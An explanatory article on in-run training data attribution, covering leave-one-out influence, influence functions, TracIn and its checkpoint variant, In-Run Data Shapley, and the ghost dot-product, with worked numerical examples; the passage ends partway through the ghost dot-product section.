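# In-run data attribution: scoring training samples from a single training run

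## What does it mean to score a training sample, and why not simply retrain?

In-run data attribution estimates how much each training sample raised or lowered a machine-learning model's loss on chosen examples, using the gradient updates from the one training run that produced the model. It is a branch of training data attribution. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace the field to statisticians who wanted to know how far a single outlier could shift a regression line. People now use training data attribution to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to choose what to train on, and to argue about what the owners of a text deserve when a model learns from it.

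All of these uses require a number for each training sample, called its attribution score. Each score relates one training sample to one query, the validation or test example (or set of examples) whose loss we want to explain. The sign convention varies between papers; here, a positive score means the sample lowered the query's loss.

### Training in brief

A neural network has parameters, adjustable numbers that together form a long vector $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly the network does on a sample $z$. Training lowers the loss in many small steps, and the simplest procedure for doing so is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

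$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

At step $t$ the program draws a small batch $B_t$ of samples and computes the gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ for each one, which points in the direction that raises the loss on that sample fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the sum of these gradients, with the learning rate $\eta_t$ setting how far. Most code averages the gradients instead, but that only rescales $\eta_t$. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a saved copy of the parameters is a checkpoint. The validation loss is the loss on examples held back from training. Most large models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients.

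Each update is a sum of per-sample terms, so each sample's effect on the parameters at one step is easy to identify. Its effect on the loss is harder to determine because the loss is nonlinear in the parameters and each later step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced.

Taylor approximation deals with the first of these problems. If the parameters change by a small amount $\Delta$, the first-order approximation treats the loss as a straight slope:

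$$\ell(\theta + \Delta, q) \approx \ell(\theta, q) + \nabla \ell(\theta, q)^\top \Delta$$

The second-order approximation adds a term for curvature, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes as the parameters change. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full.

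Researchers commonly compare scores using Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close two lists of numbers come to a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same for the ranks of the numbers, so it measures only how similarly the two lists order the samples.

### Leaving one sample out

The most natural way to find out what a sample did is to train again without it. Leave-one-out influence is the resulting change in the query's loss:

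$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, q) = \ell(\theta_{-z}, q) - \ell(\theta, q)$$

where $\theta$ comes from training on everything and $\theta_{-z}$ from training on everything except $z$. If the loss goes up when the sample is missing, the sample was helping.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The task is to predict a chair's height from its weight, using four chairs: 3 kg and 60 cm, 8.5 kg and 85 cm, 9 kg and 90 cm, and 9.5 kg and 95 cm. A line fitted to all four predicts about 95 cm for a 10 kg chair that is really 100 cm tall. Without the 3 kg chair, the line predicts exactly 100 cm. If the loss is the absolute error, removing the 3 kg chair reduces it from about 5 to 0, so that chair's influence on this prediction is about −5, where the negative sign means that including the chair made the prediction worse.

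The definition needs no assumptions about the model, and a layperson can follow it. Its first problem is that scoring $n$ samples takes $n + 1$ training runs. A million samples would need a million retrainings on top of the original run. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, covers 3.8 million training examples for Apertus-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that few organisations could afford to train twice.

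Hammoudeh and Lowd describe one way to reduce the number of retraining runs. It trains a few hundred or thousand models, each on a random subset of the data, and then compares the average query loss of the models trained with a given sample to the average of those trained without it. Because every run provides information about every sample, this method takes far fewer runs than retraining once per sample, but it still takes a lot of them.

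### Same data, different model

The second problem with retraining is that two runs on identical data produce different models, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order. Deleting one sample usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to distinguish from this variation.

A sample's leave-one-out influence often changes from one training run to another. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained a small convolutional network to tell zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images from MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), and measured the leave-one-out influence of every training image on 200 test images. Within each comparison, they used the same starting parameters with and without the deleted image. When they repeated the measurements from different starting parameters, the two sets of influences had a Pearson correlation of 0.043 and a Spearman correlation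 of 0.037, both close to zero. Changing only the order of the data gave a Pearson correlation of 0.112 and a Spearman correlation of 0.046.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether deleting each training sample had an effect that differed from zero by more than training noise would explain. When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value (roughly, the chance of seeing an effect that large from noise alone) was 0.33 for a training set of 150 digits and 0.69 for one of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. When only the make-up of the batches varied, it fell to 0.025 on the digits but stayed at 0.49 on the photographs. Only rare pairs of training and test images showed a stable effect. One sample ought to matter more than usual in training sets this small, so its effect is presumably even harder to detect in a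 set of millions.

One response is to repeat each retraining many times and take the mean. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) sets this out by splitting the result of a run on a data subset $S$ into an expected value and a noise term:

$$f_q(S, \xi) = F_q(S) + \varepsilon_q(S, \xi)$$

where $\xi$ stands for the random choices of the run. The noise averages to zero over many runs, but slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, pinning down one sample's influence to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving the error quadruples the bill, and that is for each of the $n$ samples. More queries are a poor substitute for more runs, because all the queries share the same trained model and their noise terms are correlated.

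Averaging also changes what the number is about. The mean over many retrainings describes a learning procedure: what tends to happen when someone trains this kind of network on this data. It says little about the particular model that is sitting on a server. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the point with a standard decomposition. Suppose $\hat f$ is a prediction of the query's loss after some change to the data. Its expected squared error is

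$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from random choices rather than the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore propose fixing the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice. This makes the second term zero, and the question becomes how this specific model would have turned out with different data.

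The right question depends on who is asking. A company deciding whether to license a dataset for future models cares about the training procedure, as does an attacker who plants poisoned samples without knowing what random choices the victim's run will make. Someone who wants to know why a deployed model gave a particular answer cares about that model, and so does a data owner claiming a share of its revenue. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that people are interested in the specific model in most real situations. They accept that retraining suits questions about the procedure and has the practical advantage of not requiring changes to the training code.

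Even for the training procedure, a sample's mean effect doesn't show how much the effect varies between runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two suspect samples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by a full percentage point, but only in one run out of ten, so the mean effect is the same. A developer who can train only once should delete the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best should delete the second.

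The near-zero correlations between seeds rule out leave-one-out influence as a fixed property of a sample, but each seed's influences could still be correct for the model trained with that seed. Fixing the random choices makes the definition valid for a single model, but computing the influences still takes one training run per sample.

### The classical shortcut

Statisticians could estimate a sample's effect without retraining long before neural networks became large. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought their method into modern machine learning. The method estimates what happens when one sample's weight in the training loss changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, then extrapolates to removing the sample.

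Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the training set and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. With a little extra weight on $z$, the minimum moves to $\hat\theta + \Delta$, where the gradient of the new total must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta + \Delta, z) = 0$$

A first-order Taylor expansion around $\hat\theta$ turns this into $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z) \approx 0$, with $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss. Since $\hat\theta$ is a minimum, $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero and drops out, which leaves $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$. Removing a sample from a set of $n$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the query's gradient gives the predicted change in the query's loss:

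$$\mathrm{IF}(z, q) = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

The two gradients show whether the sample and the query push the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for how strongly all the other samples constrain the parameters. One sample can move the parameters a long way in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains. Inverting $H$ is infeasible for a large network, so Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the query's gradient, once per query. Each training sample then requires one gradient and one dot product, with no retraining.

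Influence functions work very well for simple models. On a logistic regression classifier for MNIST digits, Koh and Liang compared the predictions with actual leave-one-out retraining for the 500 samples with the largest predicted influence, and the two matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, they got a Pearson correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential samples. The second result is weaker evidence because they measured the true effect by deleting the sample and training for 30,000 more steps from the already trained parameters, which left out the variation that comes from training from scratch. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained from scratch on MNIST, influence functions computed from two different initializations had a Pearson correlation of only 0.023.

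The formula requires training to have converged, because otherwise $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is not zero and does not drop out of the derivation. It also requires the loss to be strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Under these two conditions, the order of the data does not matter, since training reaches the same lowest point with any order.

### What one pass over the data does to the formula

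Language models meet neither condition. Their training sets are so large that developers often make only one pass, so each sample contributes to a single update and training stops well before convergence. Their loss is also not convex, so the final parameters depend on the path training took. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that the influence function, which is computed entirely from the final model, can't account for when a sample was used. If the same document appears once near the start of training and once near the end, both copies have the same gradient at the final parameters and must receive the same score. Their effects can differ, though, because the early copy acted on a nearly untrained network and was followed by thousands of updates, while the late copy acted on a network that had already learned most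 of what it would learn.

Timing seems to matter in practice. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of MNIST using two data orders that differed only in the positions of two samples from the same class. Standard estimators gave one of these samples a high score when it appeared early in training and a much lower score when it appeared later.

The remedy is to use the whole run instead of its endpoint. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, note that such methods relax the convexity and convergence requirements. These methods also measure something somewhat different from leave-one-out retraining. For instance, some estimate trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO), the change in the query's loss when a sample is removed from only one step and the rest of the run stays fixed.

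The choice of what to estimate can matter more than the accuracy of the estimate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked training samples for a convex classifier of clothing images, where they could compute the relevant quantities accurately. They ranked the samples by the effect of one gradient step and by the inverse-Hessian response at the optimum, and the two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. An in-run score and an influence function can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

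In-run attribution takes the path of one training run as given and computes scores from the gradients along it, either during training or afterwards from saved records. Step-wise scores measure how much a sample changed the query's loss at the steps that used it, but don't include how later steps alter its effect. Propagated scores track the sample's effect on the parameters through all the later steps to the final model.

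## How can a single run divide its fall in validation loss among the samples?

The fall in loss is easiest to divide when each training step uses one sample. If the query's loss falls from 2.31 to 2.30 at some step, that step's sample gets credit for the whole 0.01. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into an attribution method called TracIn.

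They start from an idealised score, which adds up the loss changes at every step that used the sample:

$$C(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(\theta_t, q) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, q)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the sample used at step $t$. Adding these credits over all samples counts each step exactly once. Every intermediate loss then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last losses survive:

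$$\sum_z C(z, q) = \ell(\theta_0, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q)$$

The credits therefore account for the whole fall in the query's loss over training. Some are negative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that SGD is noisy and the loss on a query doesn't have to fall at every step, even in a run that is going well. Garima and colleagues call samples with positive credit proponents of the query and those with negative credit opponents.

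The idealised score differs from leave-one-out influence, and Garima and colleagues argue that it is better when the training set contains copies or near-copies. Deleting one of two identical samples may change almost nothing because the other remains, so leave-one-out influence can be close to zero for both even if the pair mattered a great deal. The idealised score instead gives each copy the loss change at its own steps. The copies may still get unequal credit, because the later one acts on a model that has already learned from the earlier one and so may have less left to contribute.

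### Several samples in one step

Real training runs use batches, so the loss change at each step comes from the whole batch. Garima and colleagues saw "no obvious way" to divide that change among the batch's samples. The update is a sum of per-sample terms, but because the loss is curved, two terms together can change the loss by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Suppose the query's loss has gradient $(1, 2)$ at the current parameters and its Hessian is the identity matrix. If the parameters move by $(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$, the query's loss changes by

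$$\Delta_1 + 2\Delta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2)$$

The batch contains sample A, with gradient $(2, 1)$, and sample B, with gradient $(1, -1)$. The learning rate is 0.1 and SGD adds the gradients, so the parameters move by $-0.1 \times (3, 0) = (-0.3, 0)$. The query's loss changes by $-0.3 + 0.045$, a fall of 0.255.

One way to divide the fall of 0.255 is to credit each sample with the fall it would have produced alone. A alone would have lowered the loss by 0.375, and B alone would have raised it by 0.11, so the credits add up to 0.265, which is too much. Another way is to credit each sample with the difference its removal from the batch would make. Removing A would turn the fall of 0.255 into a rise of 0.11, so A gets 0.365. Removing B would increase the fall to 0.375, so B gets −0.12. These credits add up to 0.245, which is too little.

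TracIn gets around the problem by ignoring the curvature. With the first-order Taylor approximation, the fall in the query's loss at one step is

$$\ell(\theta_t, q) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, q) \approx -\nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^\top (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) = \sum_{z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

The right-hand side has one term per sample, so each sample takes its own term. Summing over the steps that used the sample gives its TracIn score:

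$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

Garima and colleagues average the gradients, so their version carries an extra factor of $1/b$ for a batch of $b$ samples.

The dot product is positive when the sample's gradient and the query's gradient point in broadly the same direction, so that a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. It also grows with the length of each gradient. A sample that the model gets badly wrong has a long gradient, so it tends to be a strong proponent or opponent of many unrelated queries. Garima and colleagues had this problem with a classifier of encyclopedia entries. To find informative opponents for an entry on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister and president, they first had to filter out the training entries that the model misclassified. The top remaining opponents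 were entries on artists with some link to politics, including an Irish musician whose father was a politician.

In the two-parameter example, A's first-order credit is $0.1 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1) = 0.4$ and B's is $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 - 2 \times 1) = -0.1$. The credits now add up to the predicted fall of 0.3, but the actual fall is 0.255. This gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the credits shrink only in proportion to it, so the approximation is good when the learning rate is small.

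This also suggests a test, which is to compare the sum of the first-order credits with the actual change in loss at each step. Garima and colleagues did this on MNIST with a network of 240,000 parameters and 100 random test images. Treating each pair of a step and a test image as one data point, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. That is good evidence for the approximation on a small network, but Pearson correlation ignores scale, so it would be just as high if every prediction were a fifth too large. The test also checks only the total for each batch, not how it is divided among the samples.

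### Scores from saved checkpoints

The TracIn formula needs the parameters at every step. Either the query must be available while the model trains, or someone has to replay the whole run later. Garima and colleagues considered both impractical and proposed a version that needs only $k$ saved checkpoints, which they call TracInCP:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z)$$

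where $\theta_{t_i}$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate leading up to it. The derivation assumes that the run uses every sample exactly once between one checkpoint and the next, and that the learning rate stays constant in between. It also replaces the parameters at the moment of use with those at the next checkpoint.

These assumptions fit a model that trains for many epochs with a checkpoint at the end of each, but they fit large language models badly. When a run makes a single pass over the data, it uses each sample once, so only a single checkpoint at the end would satisfy the first assumption. If a developer saves five checkpoints during that pass and applies the formula anyway, every sample gets credit five times, although the run used it only once.

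Garima and colleagues also interpret the formula as the influence a sample would have had if the run had visited it at each checkpoint, which lets them score samples that were never in the training set. But such a score describes a hypothetical visit rather than what happened in the run.

The checkpoint version also discards the order of the data within each interval. Garima and colleagues see this as an improvement in a sense, because a different run would use a different order. Ignoring the order suits questions about the training procedure, but not questions about one particular model.

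The choice of checkpoints also matters. On MNIST, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training correlated better with the step-by-step scores than those from the final checkpoint. Adding checkpoints improved the correlation, especially checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast. Late checkpoints add little because the gradients are tiny by then. Garima and colleagues also advise against very early checkpoints, when the loss fluctuates. Wang and colleagues, whose own method uses every step, object that checkpoint scores can differ greatly from step-by-step scores and depend heavily on which checkpoints a researcher picks.

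The best-known test of TracInCP uses mislabelled images. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Each changed label became the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. They then trained a new network on the altered data and computed each image's self-influence, which is its score with itself as the query. A mislabelled image is usually an outlier, so training on it greatly lowers the loss on its own wrong label, and its self-influence is high.

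Sorting the images by self-influence put more than 80% of the mislabelled ones in the first 20% of the ranking. Influence functions and representer points (a method based on the network's last layer) each put less than 50% there. A random ordering would put 20% there, and a perfect one would put all of them in the first 10%. Scores from the 30th checkpoint put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while those from the 150th put more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

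The comparison is somewhat weaker than it looks. Influence functions required too much computation for the whole network, so Garima and colleagues used only the last layer for both methods, and the result may not hold for scores computed from all the parameters. More importantly, self-influence measures a sample's effect on its own loss, so a method could be excellent at finding outliers and still be poor at explaining the loss on a separate validation example.

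### Dividing a step by the Shapley value

The first-order formula divides the fall in loss neatly only because it leaves out the curvature that made the division difficult. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang et al.) offers a more principled rule, In-Run Data Shapley. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory that divides a total among participants by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. The paper received one of three honorable mentions at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

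Earlier work applied the Shapley value to training data using whole training runs. The value of a group of samples was the performance of a model trained on that group alone, so an exact calculation needed a separate run for every possible subset of the data. It also wasn't clear whether each small subset should get its own learning rate and batch size, since the best settings depend on how much data there is. In-Run Data Shapley instead applies the Shapley value to a single training step, with the settings used in the actual run. Wang and colleagues mention a similar idea from 2020 in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model in rounds and the Shapley value divides the credit for each round.

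The participants are the samples in the batch $B_t$. The utility of a subset $S$ is the amount by which the query's loss would have fallen if the step had used only that subset:

$$U_t(S) = \ell(\theta_t, q) - \ell\Big(\theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),\; q\Big)$$

Wang and colleagues define utility as the new loss minus the old one, so a helpful subset has negative utility. But in their experiments, they treat negative scores as a sign of harmful data. The formula here has the opposite sign so that it agrees with how they interpret scores in their experiments, and all the formulas below follow this convention.

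For a batch of $n$ samples, the Shapley value of sample $z$ is

$$\phi_z(U_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq B_t \setminus \{z\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \big[U_t(S \cup \{z\}) - U_t(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in utility when $z$ is added to a subset $S$ that doesn't contain it. The formula averages this change over all subsets of a given size and then over all sizes. Equivalently, if the samples are added to the step one at a time, the result is the change in utility when $z$ is added, averaged over all possible orders.

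With only A and B in the batch, there are two orders. A adds 0.375 if it joins first and 0.365 if it joins after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.37. B adds −0.11 if it joins first and −0.12 if it joins after A, so its Shapley value is −0.115. The two values add up to 0.255, the fall that the step produced. Shapley values always add up to the step's fall, for the same reason that the credits add up when a run uses one sample per step. Within each order, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the full batch. Since this total is the same for every order, averaging over the orders doesn't change it.

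The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Null player: a sample that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Symmetry: two samples that add the same amount to every subset of the others get the same score.
- Linearity: if a utility is a weighted sum of two utilities, each sample's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for the two.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the utility of the full set.

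Efficiency is the axiom that rules out crediting each sample with the effect of removing it from the batch. That method satisfies the other three axioms, but its scores totaled 0.245 in the example. Wang and colleagues cite researchers who argue that many machine-learning applications don't need efficiency, and dropping it allows a whole family of alternative scores. Efficiency matters most when the scores are meant to be shares of something, such as royalties, and matters little when they are only used to rank samples.

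Linearity is what turns a rule for one step into a score for the whole run. Wang and colleagues define the utility of the run as the sum of the utilities of its steps, so a sample's total score is the sum of its scores at each step:

$$\phi_z(U) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_z(U_t)$$

A sample outside the batch is a null player at that step, so its score for that step is zero. Linearity also makes it easy to use a validation set as the query, because a training sample's score for the set is the sum of its scores for the set's members.

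The axioms guarantee a unique way to divide a given utility, but not that the utility was the right one to choose. Each term in the sum $\sum_t U_t(S)$ starts from $\theta_t, the parameters that the full batches had produced by then. The sum therefore doesn't correspond to any run that could take place, although Wang and colleagues describe it roughly as the result of training on the subset $S$ alone. They say they work step by step because the outcome of a particular run depends on the sequence of samples, while the Shapley value requires a utility that depends only on which samples are in the set, and extending its axioms to sequences isn't straightforward. Researchers disagree about how much it matters that such step-wise scores ignore later steps.

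### Two closed forms

A batch of 16 samples has 65,536 subsets, and calculating the Shapley value directly would require computing the query's loss for each subset at every step. Wang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the utility with a Taylor approximation, for which the average over subsets has an exact formula.

Write $g_q$ for the query's gradient at $\theta_t$, $g_z$ for the gradient of sample $z$, and $H_q$ for the Hessian of the query's loss. To second order, the utility of a subset is

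$$U_t(S) \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_q^\top g_z \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \Big(\sum_{z \in S} g_z\Big)^{\!\top} H_q \Big(\sum_{z \in S} g_z\Big)$$

The first-order version keeps only the first sum. In that case, a sample adds $\eta_t\, g_q^\top g_z$ to the utility whichever samples are already in the subset. An average of identical numbers is the same number, so the first-order Shapley value is

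$$\phi_z^{(1)} = \eta_t\, g_q^\top g_z$$

This equals the TracIn credit for one step. Garima and colleagues adopted this division because it was the natural way to split a sum. It is also the only division that satisfies the axioms when the loss is treated as linear. Wang and colleagues use "TracIN-Ideal" for the sum of dot products over all steps, whereas in the original paper TracInIdeal is the exact loss change with one sample per step.

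The second-order version has to divide the curvature term as well. Multiplying out the product gives a term $g_z^\top H_q\, g_z$ for each sample in the subset and a term $2 g_z^\top H_q\, g_j$ for each pair of samples. When $z$ joins, it brings in its own term and one pair term for each sample $j$ that is already there. In a random order, $j$ comes before $z$ half of the time, so on average $z$ gets half of each pair term and $j$ gets the other half. Adding $z$'s own term to its half of every pair term gives

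$$\phi_z^{(2)} = \eta_t\, g_q^\top g_z \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_z^\top H_q \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j$$

The sum runs over the whole batch, including $z$ itself. Unlike the influence function, the formula doesn't invert a Hessian. Computing the product doesn't require building $H_q$ or any single sample's gradient.

In the example, the gradients of A and B add up to $(3, 0)$. The dot product of A's gradient with this sum is 6, so A's credit falls from 0.4 to $0.4 - 0.005 \times 6 = 0.37$. For B the dot product is 3, so its credit falls from −0.1 to −0.115. These credits exactly equal the Shapley values found earlier by averaging over the two orderings, because the loss in the example has no terms beyond the second order.

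| How to credit the samples | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect if the step used only that sample | 0.375 | −0.11 | 0.265 |
| Effect of removing it from the batch | 0.365 | −0.12 | 0.245 |
| First-order formula | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second-order formula | 0.37 | −0.115 | 0.255 |

The extra term, which Wang and colleagues describe as the interaction between a sample and the rest of the batch, also includes the sample's own curvature. Of the 0.03 that A loses, 0.005 is due to B. The other 0.025 comes from A's own gradient and would be there even if the step had used A alone.

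The interaction is larger when samples resemble each other. Wang and colleagues explain that when a batch contains many similar samples, each one's score is lower, so the score reflects how unusual a sample is as well as how relevant. If B is replaced with a copy of A, the gradients add up to $(4, 2)$. The dot product of this sum with A's gradient is 10, so each copy gets $0.4 - 0.005 \times 10 = 0.35$, while A on its own would get 0.375. The first-order formula gives 0.4 in both cases, so it doesn't account for the duplication.

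The reduction is small, and the two copies together still get 0.7, almost twice as much as A alone. That is correct for a single step, since the second copy moves the parameters further in a useful direction, but a data buyer might expect a larger discount for duplicates. The extra term also covers only samples in the same batch. If the run uses the copies at different steps, the earlier copy affects the later one's score only by changing the parameters and therefore the gradients.

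*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an alternative to the Taylor approximation that divides a step exactly for any smooth model. The method draws a straight line between the parameters before and after the step, keeps the training gradients fixed, and averages the query's gradient along the line. A sample's share is the dot product of its part of the update with this average gradient, and the shares add up to the full change. The paper divides the change in the model's output, but the same method works for the query's loss.

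In the example, the query's gradient moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(0.7, 2)$ along the line and averages $(0.85, 2)$. A's share of the fall is therefore $0.1 \times (0.85 \times 2 + 2 \times 1) = 0.37$, and B's is −0.115. The second-order formula gives the same shares, as it does whenever the loss is quadratic along the step. For other losses, the exact method needs the query's gradient at several points on the line, which adds computation to every step.

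Adding up loss changes along the training path predates both methods. *LCA* (2019) did this to divide each step's loss change among the model's parameters rather than among the samples. *ExPLAIND* (2025) extends the exact division to AdamW, with a separate term for the part of the update that comes from regularization and so can't be attributed to any sample.

### How close the approximations come

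Wang and colleagues measured the Taylor errors on a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters that they trained on the Pile, a large text collection. For a given batch, they drew 20 random subsets, computed the utility of each directly, and compared it with both approximations. The first-order approximation was generally off by less than 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and less than 10% at 0.0001. With the second-order term, the errors were below 2% and 4%, respectively. These averages exclude 20% of the results as outliers, because the relative error becomes very large when the true utility is close to zero.

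The errors are larger at the smaller learning rate, even though smaller steps should make a Taylor approximation more accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they measured the errors. A smaller step changes the loss by less, so numerical errors in the computation are larger relative to that change.

Those percentages come from the 2024 preprint. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues replaced them with correlations and found that the first-order approximation had a Spearman correlation above 0.94 with the true utility. Adding the second-order term brought no notable improvement.

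The conference version also tests the scores themselves, which are closer to what users care about. Wang and colleagues estimated the Shapley values of the 16 samples in a batch by averaging over 1,000 random orders, with no Taylor approximation, and compared these estimates with the scores from the formulas. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the maximum in their training run, the two methods ranked the samples almost the same way, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.005, which is far higher than developers normally use for pretraining.

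The second-order term seems to make little practical difference. In a small test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method separated mislabelled images from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. First-order scores reached 0.678 and second-order scores 0.680, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. Influence functions reached 0.654, so TracIn's wide lead over them on CIFAR-10 did not reappear in this setting. A simpler method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours beat them all, at 0.76. Because the second-order version roughly halves training speed, the first-order formula looks like the sensible default unless the learning rate is unusually high or exact totals matter.

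The totals are exact only if the run also uses SGD. The utility function describes a plain SGD step, but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW. Their accuracy checks therefore compare the formulas with steps that the run never took, and the scores add up to the falls in loss that SGD would have produced from each point on the path, not the fall that actually happened. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.11 between SGD-based scores and the samples' true contributions under Adam.

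## How are the scores computed without slowing training down?

The first-order score needs one dot product per sample at each step, between the sample's gradient and the query's. Ordinary training code can't provide these dot products because it never computes the gradient of a single sample. Backpropagation, which finds gradients by passing error signals backwards through the network, runs on the whole batch at once and returns only the sum of the gradients, which is all SGD needs.

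A developer could get the separate gradients by running backpropagation on one sample at a time. But GPUs are fast because they process many samples in parallel, so Wang and colleagues expect this to slow training by at least a factor of the batch size. The other option is to keep every sample's gradient in memory during a batched pass. This takes a lot of memory because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For GPT-2's 124 million parameters, a gradient in 32-bit numbers is about 0.5 GB per sample, or 8 GB for a batch of 16. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, put the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 GB per sample, even in 16-bit numbers.

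Using only the last layer's gradients, as Garima and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, saves memory, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of layer can distort the scores.

### The ghost dot-product

Wang and colleagues' ghost dot-product computes the dot product of two gradients without forming either gradient. It relies on the structure of linear layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters.

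A linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, so input $a_i$ contributes $a_i W_{ij}$ to output $j$. If $W_{ij}$ rises by a tiny amount, output $j$ changes by $a_i$ times that amount. The loss then changes by $b_j$ times the change in output $j$, where $b$ is the output gradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is therefore $a_i b_j$, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product $a b^\top$, which contains all such products.

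To take the dot product of two of these tables, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. With primes marking the second sample, the sum splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{i,j} (a_i b_j)(a'_i b'_j) = \Big(\sum_i a_i a'_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j b_j b'_j\Big) = (a^\top a')(b^\top b')$$

Suppose the first sample has input $(1, 2)$ and output gradient $(1, -1)$, while the second has input $(2, 0)$ and output gradient $(3, 1)$. The dot product of the inputs is $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0 = 2$ and that of the output gradients is $1 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 2$, so the answer is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The long way is to write out both gradients:

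$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matching entries gives $6 - 2 + 0 + 0 = 4$ again.

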